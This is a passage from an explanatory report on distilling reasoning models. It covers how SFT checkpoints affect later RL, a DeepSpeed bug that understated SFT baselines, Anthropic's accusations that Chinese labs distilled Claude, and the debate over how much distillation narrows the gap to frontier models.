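| Student | Before | On-policy distillation | Distilled RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.3 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.9 | 44.8 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 31.7 | 35.3 | 40.0 |

The reward helped most with the third student, which had learned its reasoning from a different family of models. But improving on distillation doesn't mean the student outperforms the teacher, and Distilled RL shares a weakness with GRPO. When all of the student's answers to a question are wrong, the advantages are zero and the teacher's weights can't change that. The student can then improve on those questions, where it most needs a teacher, only through what carries over from questions it can already solve.

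## How far distillation can take a developer towards the frontier

Developers of strong reasoning models usually run RL on the student after distillation. The value of the teacher's answers then depends on how good the student is after RL, and SFT can make RL easier or harder.

### What SFT leaves for RL

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, repeated Chu and colleagues' card game and navigation task and added a task on matrices. They saved many checkpoints during SFT and started RL from each one. In the card game, Llama's score under the changed rule peaked early, around checkpoint 140, and then fell, while its score under the training rule kept rising. RL recovered part of the loss but hardly ever took the model above its early peak. Chu and colleagues had started RL from a single checkpoint. If the model was already past its peak at that checkpoint,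 some of the improvement they credited to RL was performance that the model had lost during SFT and then regained.

RL helped only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, where the model solved roughly 40 to 80 per cent of hands under the training rule. Outside that range, nearly all attempts failed or nearly all succeeded, and RL learns little from rewards that hardly vary.

Jin and colleagues then tried a more realistic sequence of SFT on long reasoning from the Open-R1 project followed by RL on mathematics problems. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's percentage scores on tests outside mathematics.

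| Test | Best SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| Safety | 74.5 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 33.9 | 32.8 | 33.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate knowledge) | 27.7 | 26.4 | 32.1 |
| Average | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |

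On average, RL recovered most of the loss, but instruction following hardly recovered, while scores on the two knowledge tests ended above their earlier level. The MMLU-Pro scores are all multiples of one seventieth, so the sample was probably 70 questions. In that case, RL's lead over the best SFT checkpoint would be three questions. The researchers chose that checkpoint by its average on these same tests, which inflates its average.

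Not every model peaks early in SFT. The Shanghai team's 14-billion-parameter student got worse at first and recovered later. But both experiments show that how SFT compares with RL depends heavily on when the SFT stops.

A developer who picks the SFT model with the highest score may not end up with the best model after RL. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT and then GRPO, using more than a million GPU hours. In their experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained only 43 per cent of the variation in the score after RL.

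Two common practices raised the SFT score without a matching gain after RL. One was repeating the SFT data. Mistral-NeMo-12B's SFT score kept rising for up to four passes, but its score after RL stopped rising after two. A Qwen3 model got much better with SFT but ended up worse after RL than it would have without SFT. The other was training on the shortest solutions, which are closer to what the model would have written itself. This raised the SFT score quickly, but the model gained less from RL than one trained on a random selection.

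Kang and colleagues found two better predictors. The first is the model's loss on reasoning examples it hasn't trained on, which rises when the model overfits. The second is pass@k for a large $k$, because GRPO has more correct answers to reinforce when the model can solve many problems at least occasionally. These predictors explained up to 50 percentage points more of the variation.

This complicates Kopiczko and colleagues' advice to repeat a small dataset many times, since they measured the benefit straight after SFT. But in most of Kang and colleagues' experiments, moderate repetition helped both before and after RL, with two passes over half the examples beating one pass over all of them. According to Yu and colleagues, some newer methods prepare for RL by changing the SFT loss to keep some probability on alternatives to the teacher's tokens, so that the model still has other solutions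 to explore.

### A software error that made SFT look weak

Other researchers have tried to avoid the problem by mixing SFT and RL in a single stage, and several reported better results than SFT followed by RL. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of that advantage to faulty software.

To save memory, training programs often split a batch of examples into smaller pieces and add up their gradients before updating the model. In DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, one memory-saving setting used only the gradients from the first piece and gave no warning. A second bug, in a program called OpenRLHF, gave the wrong weight to answers of different lengths. Fixing both raised the average score of the same SFT run from 48.3 to 54.0 per cent. The mixed methods ran on other software, so the DeepSpeed bug weakened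 only the SFT models they were compared with.

The table shows average mathematics scores after the corrections. The two columns use somewhat different sets of tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| Best published mixed method | 53.2 | 21.5 |

Bugs don't explain every difference. Much of the apparent lead of SRFT, the best mixed method for Qwen, came from comparing it with an SFT baseline whose learning rate was ten times lower than the one Limozin and colleagues used. SRFT also remains slightly ahead on science and general knowledge, at 62.5 per cent against 59.9. The DeepSpeed bug dates from September 2024, so any later study that used the same setting for SFT, including those comparing SFT with RL, may have understated how well SFT can perform.

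Llama-3.1-8B is the clearest example of a teacher's answers helping RL. Its pretraining included little mathematical reasoning. After SFT on answers from DeepSeek-R1, it began RL with about 60 per cent of the possible reward, while the mixed methods started near zero and improved slowly. Distillation makes RL productive for a model like this, but in Kang and colleagues' experiment it harmed the Qwen3 model, which was already good at reasoning.

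### The accusations against Chinese developers

The same question has become a political dispute because several Chinese companies have nearly caught up with American ones while using much less computing power. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaching its terms by collecting its models' answers to train their own. It later made a similar accusation against Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026), by the American policy organisation SCSP, gives the Alibaba figures.

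| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main capabilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

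Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Its figures show how much text the laboratories collected, but not how much any model improved as a result. SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified these figures. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it sells competing models and supports the chip export controls that its report defends.

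The accusations grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026).

Moonshot denies that distillation explains the model. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (Li, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who heads Moonshot's enterprise business, attributed K3's gains to original changes in architecture. He said a new optimiser got as much from 20 trillion tokens of training data as would otherwise take 40 trillion. In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies distil Chinese models.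 Outside researchers also pointed to the lack of public evidence, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

Moonshot's reply and the accusation could both be true. A better architecture improves pretraining, and a developer can still use another company's answers afterwards. Proving that Moonshot collected the answers also wouldn't establish how much they helped.

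### The case that distillation matters a great deal

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one early example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

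Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, takes a position between these in Stratechery's *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?*. He thinks distillation gives Chinese companies a big advantage, though it doesn't account for everything they have achieved, and that this advantage has grown as RL has become more important. RL needs environments, which are tasks where a program or another model can judge the result, and these are expensive to build. Thompson argues that instead of building them from scratch, "Chinese labs can simply use frontier labs models as teachers".

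He also quotes the investors Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler, who argue more narrowly that Chinese companies have strong researchers and pretrained models of their own, and that distillation helps them with the expensive last step from a good model to one near the frontier. Even if distillation accounts for a small share of a Chinese model's total ability, they argue, it could account for much of the model's lead over American open models, whose developers have to obey the American companies' terms.

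The quantities Anthropic reported are large enough to matter. Nathan Lambert estimated in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens in total, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. His team's SFT dataset for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but on the same assumption they would contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the amount needed to distil R1 into a smaller model at around 4 billion. DeepSeek's models were already strong, so the same amount of text would probably have helped them less, but the number of exchanges alone isn't enough to conclude that the effect was small.

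The most careful estimate of the benefit comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It concluded that without distillation, a developer would probably need several times as much computing power to reach broadly similar abilities. The saving can be far greater on particular benchmarks. Judging by the models distilled from R1, matching their scores without distillation would take several times as much pretraining computation for graduate science questions, and hundreds of times as much or more for school competition mathematics.

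Results vary widely between benchmarks, which is a reason for doubt, and Epoch AI itself calls the evidence patchy. Some of it comes from OpenAI's "mini" models, which are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56 per cent of comparisons, but the smaller models are worse at recalling facts. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power without closing it. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

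### The case that RL matters more

In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, a response to Thompson, Lambert says Chinese developers use other models' answers mainly for SFT or for midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on selected data. He says the answers introduce a way of reasoning and are most useful when a developer moves into a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics. The developer then goes through a long process of generating more data, filtering it and running extensive RL. As RL supplies more of the final performance, distillation can supply a smaller share. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation adds still more steps between the first borrowed answers and the finished model.

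Lambert rejects the idea that Chinese companies use the strongest American models as teachers during RL itself. He argues that this would cost too much and that a model that grades answers is an unreliable source of reward. He had also pointed out in Interconnects that most of the computation in RL goes into generating answers, which have to come from the model being trained.

That last point is correct but doesn't fully answer Thompson, because although the rollouts must be the student's own, the tasks and grading can come from elsewhere. Anthropic says that distillers collect answers to train on or generate tens of thousands of tasks for RL, and that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria. Lambert acknowledges the grading, but thinks the numbers were so small that it was probably an experiment. The disagreement is therefore about whether other companies' models supply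 a large share of the RL tasks, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

Beren Millidge goes further than Lambert and argues that losing access to American models wouldn't slow Chinese developers much. Millidge works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, so he has direct experience of the method and an interest in how people regard it. He says that the large gains come from RL with checkable rewards, and that training on another model's reasoning only gives the model a good start. A developer without that reasoning could run repeated rounds of rejection sampling until RL had enough successes to reinforce. This would take more computation, but DeepSeek showed in the R1 paper that a model can learn to reason through RL alone.

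Millidge also argues that American companies do something similar when they pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese companies could hire experts too, but another model's answers are far cheaper. This is a good argument that Chinese companies could replace the data they get from distillation. It is a weaker argument that distillation matters little, because saving a lot of money and computation is a substantial advantage to a company short of both.

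Millidge thinks getting the first few successes is rarely the main obstacle in RL. Limozin and colleagues' experiment with Llama is a counterexample, though it used a small model with little mathematical training. The large Chinese base models are much stronger, so Millidge's view probably fits them better in mathematics and programming than in fields where they have little data.

Kevin Xu of Interconnected Capital reached a similar conclusion after visiting most of the leading Chinese laboratories. On his blog, Interconnected, he describes distillation as a shortcut for independent companies that lack good data. China has no equivalent of the American firms that sell expert-written examples, and one team told his group that the local suppliers it had tried were of poor quality. Xu expects that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback, mainly for the independents, because companies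 such as Alibaba can use data from their other businesses. As evidence, he noted that Anthropic hadn't accused the big technology companies of distillation. Anthropic later accused Alibaba, citing more than twice as many exchanges as it had for MiniMax, which weakens that part of his argument.

### A model trained without borrowed reasoning

Few large developers have tried to train a model without any answers from other models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes one such attempt. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens of text written by people, left out all synthetic data from language models, and tried to remove AI-generated text from the collected material. The model had no examples of reasoning to imitate before RL and learned to reason over thousands of RL steps.

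It scored 97.0 per cent on AIME 2025, 94.5 per cent on AIME 2026 and 87.7 per cent on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can solve real software problems, it scored 52.8 per cent. Microsoft describes it as competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a strong model but not one of Anthropic's most capable.

This is good evidence that a developer can reach a high level in mathematics and programming without training on another company's reasoning. Millidge doubts that Microsoft removed all of it, since such text is now all over the internet. Some probably did get through. But a model pretrained on data with scattered examples is very different from a student trained on millions of selected answers.

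Microsoft did use distillation to train MAI-Thinking-1, but with its own models as teachers. It trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then combined their abilities in a single model. It also used self-distillation to keep its RL runs going. The model is therefore a test only of how far a developer can get without other companies' teachers.

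Microsoft's example also doesn't show what the company gave up by avoiding distillation. To measure that, somebody would have to train the same base model twice, once with a teacher's answers before RL and once without. Microsoft pretrained the model on about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, and a company with less computing power might not have been able to take the same route. Microsoft says it avoided distillation because imitated abilities are less robust and less suited to long RL runs. Kang and colleagues' results give that some support, but only for small models and for SFT that went on too long.

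### What the gap between open and closed models can show

If distillation were enough to match a teacher model, the developers accused of it should be almost level with the leading American companies. The usual measure of the gap compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

| Measure (2026) | How far open-weight models trail |
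|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks (May) | 4 months |
| Cyber capabilities, UK government institute (August) | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, Epoch AI (September) | About 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities, Epoch AI (October) | 6 to 7 months |

The first figure is an average since January. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and the gap had grown slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The UK figure comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and the last two come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Kimi K3 later came closer, scoring 158 on the index against 163 for Claude Fable 5.

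A lag of a few months is consistent with both sides of the dispute. A company that distils has to wait for its teacher's release, collect answers and train on them, so it would always be behind. A company that relies on its own research but has a tenth of the computing power would probably be behind too. SCSP, which regards distillation as a serious threat, accepts that benchmarks can't separate the two explanations.

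The comparison between open and closed models also doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because American companies distil their own closed models and Chinese open models contain a good deal of original work. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) adds that a single figure doesn't show which abilities the open models have and which they lack. The longer lags on cyber tasks and furniture photographs may mean that developers concentrate on the most popular benchmarks, which they could do with or without a teacher model.

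Kimi K3 would be a more informative case if its training history were public. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late for Moonshot to have distilled much from it into K3, and in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* he judged that distillation from closed American models contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". If he is right, Moonshot came within five points of Fable largely without distilling it, although earlier Claude models may have helped. The same score would instead show how much a student can gain from a strong teacher in a short time if Kratsios is right. Kratsios hasn't published the information behind his claim, and Lambert is inferring from release dates and the quality of Moonshot's other work.

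Cutting off other developers' access to the best models would be a stronger test. Epoch AI points out that leading companies could keep those models for themselves or for selected customers. If they did, Millidge and Xu would expect the gap to widen only briefly, while Meyer and Buhler's argument implies that it would stay wider. The result could still be hard to interpret, because changes in the supply of chips could widen or narrow the gap at the same time.
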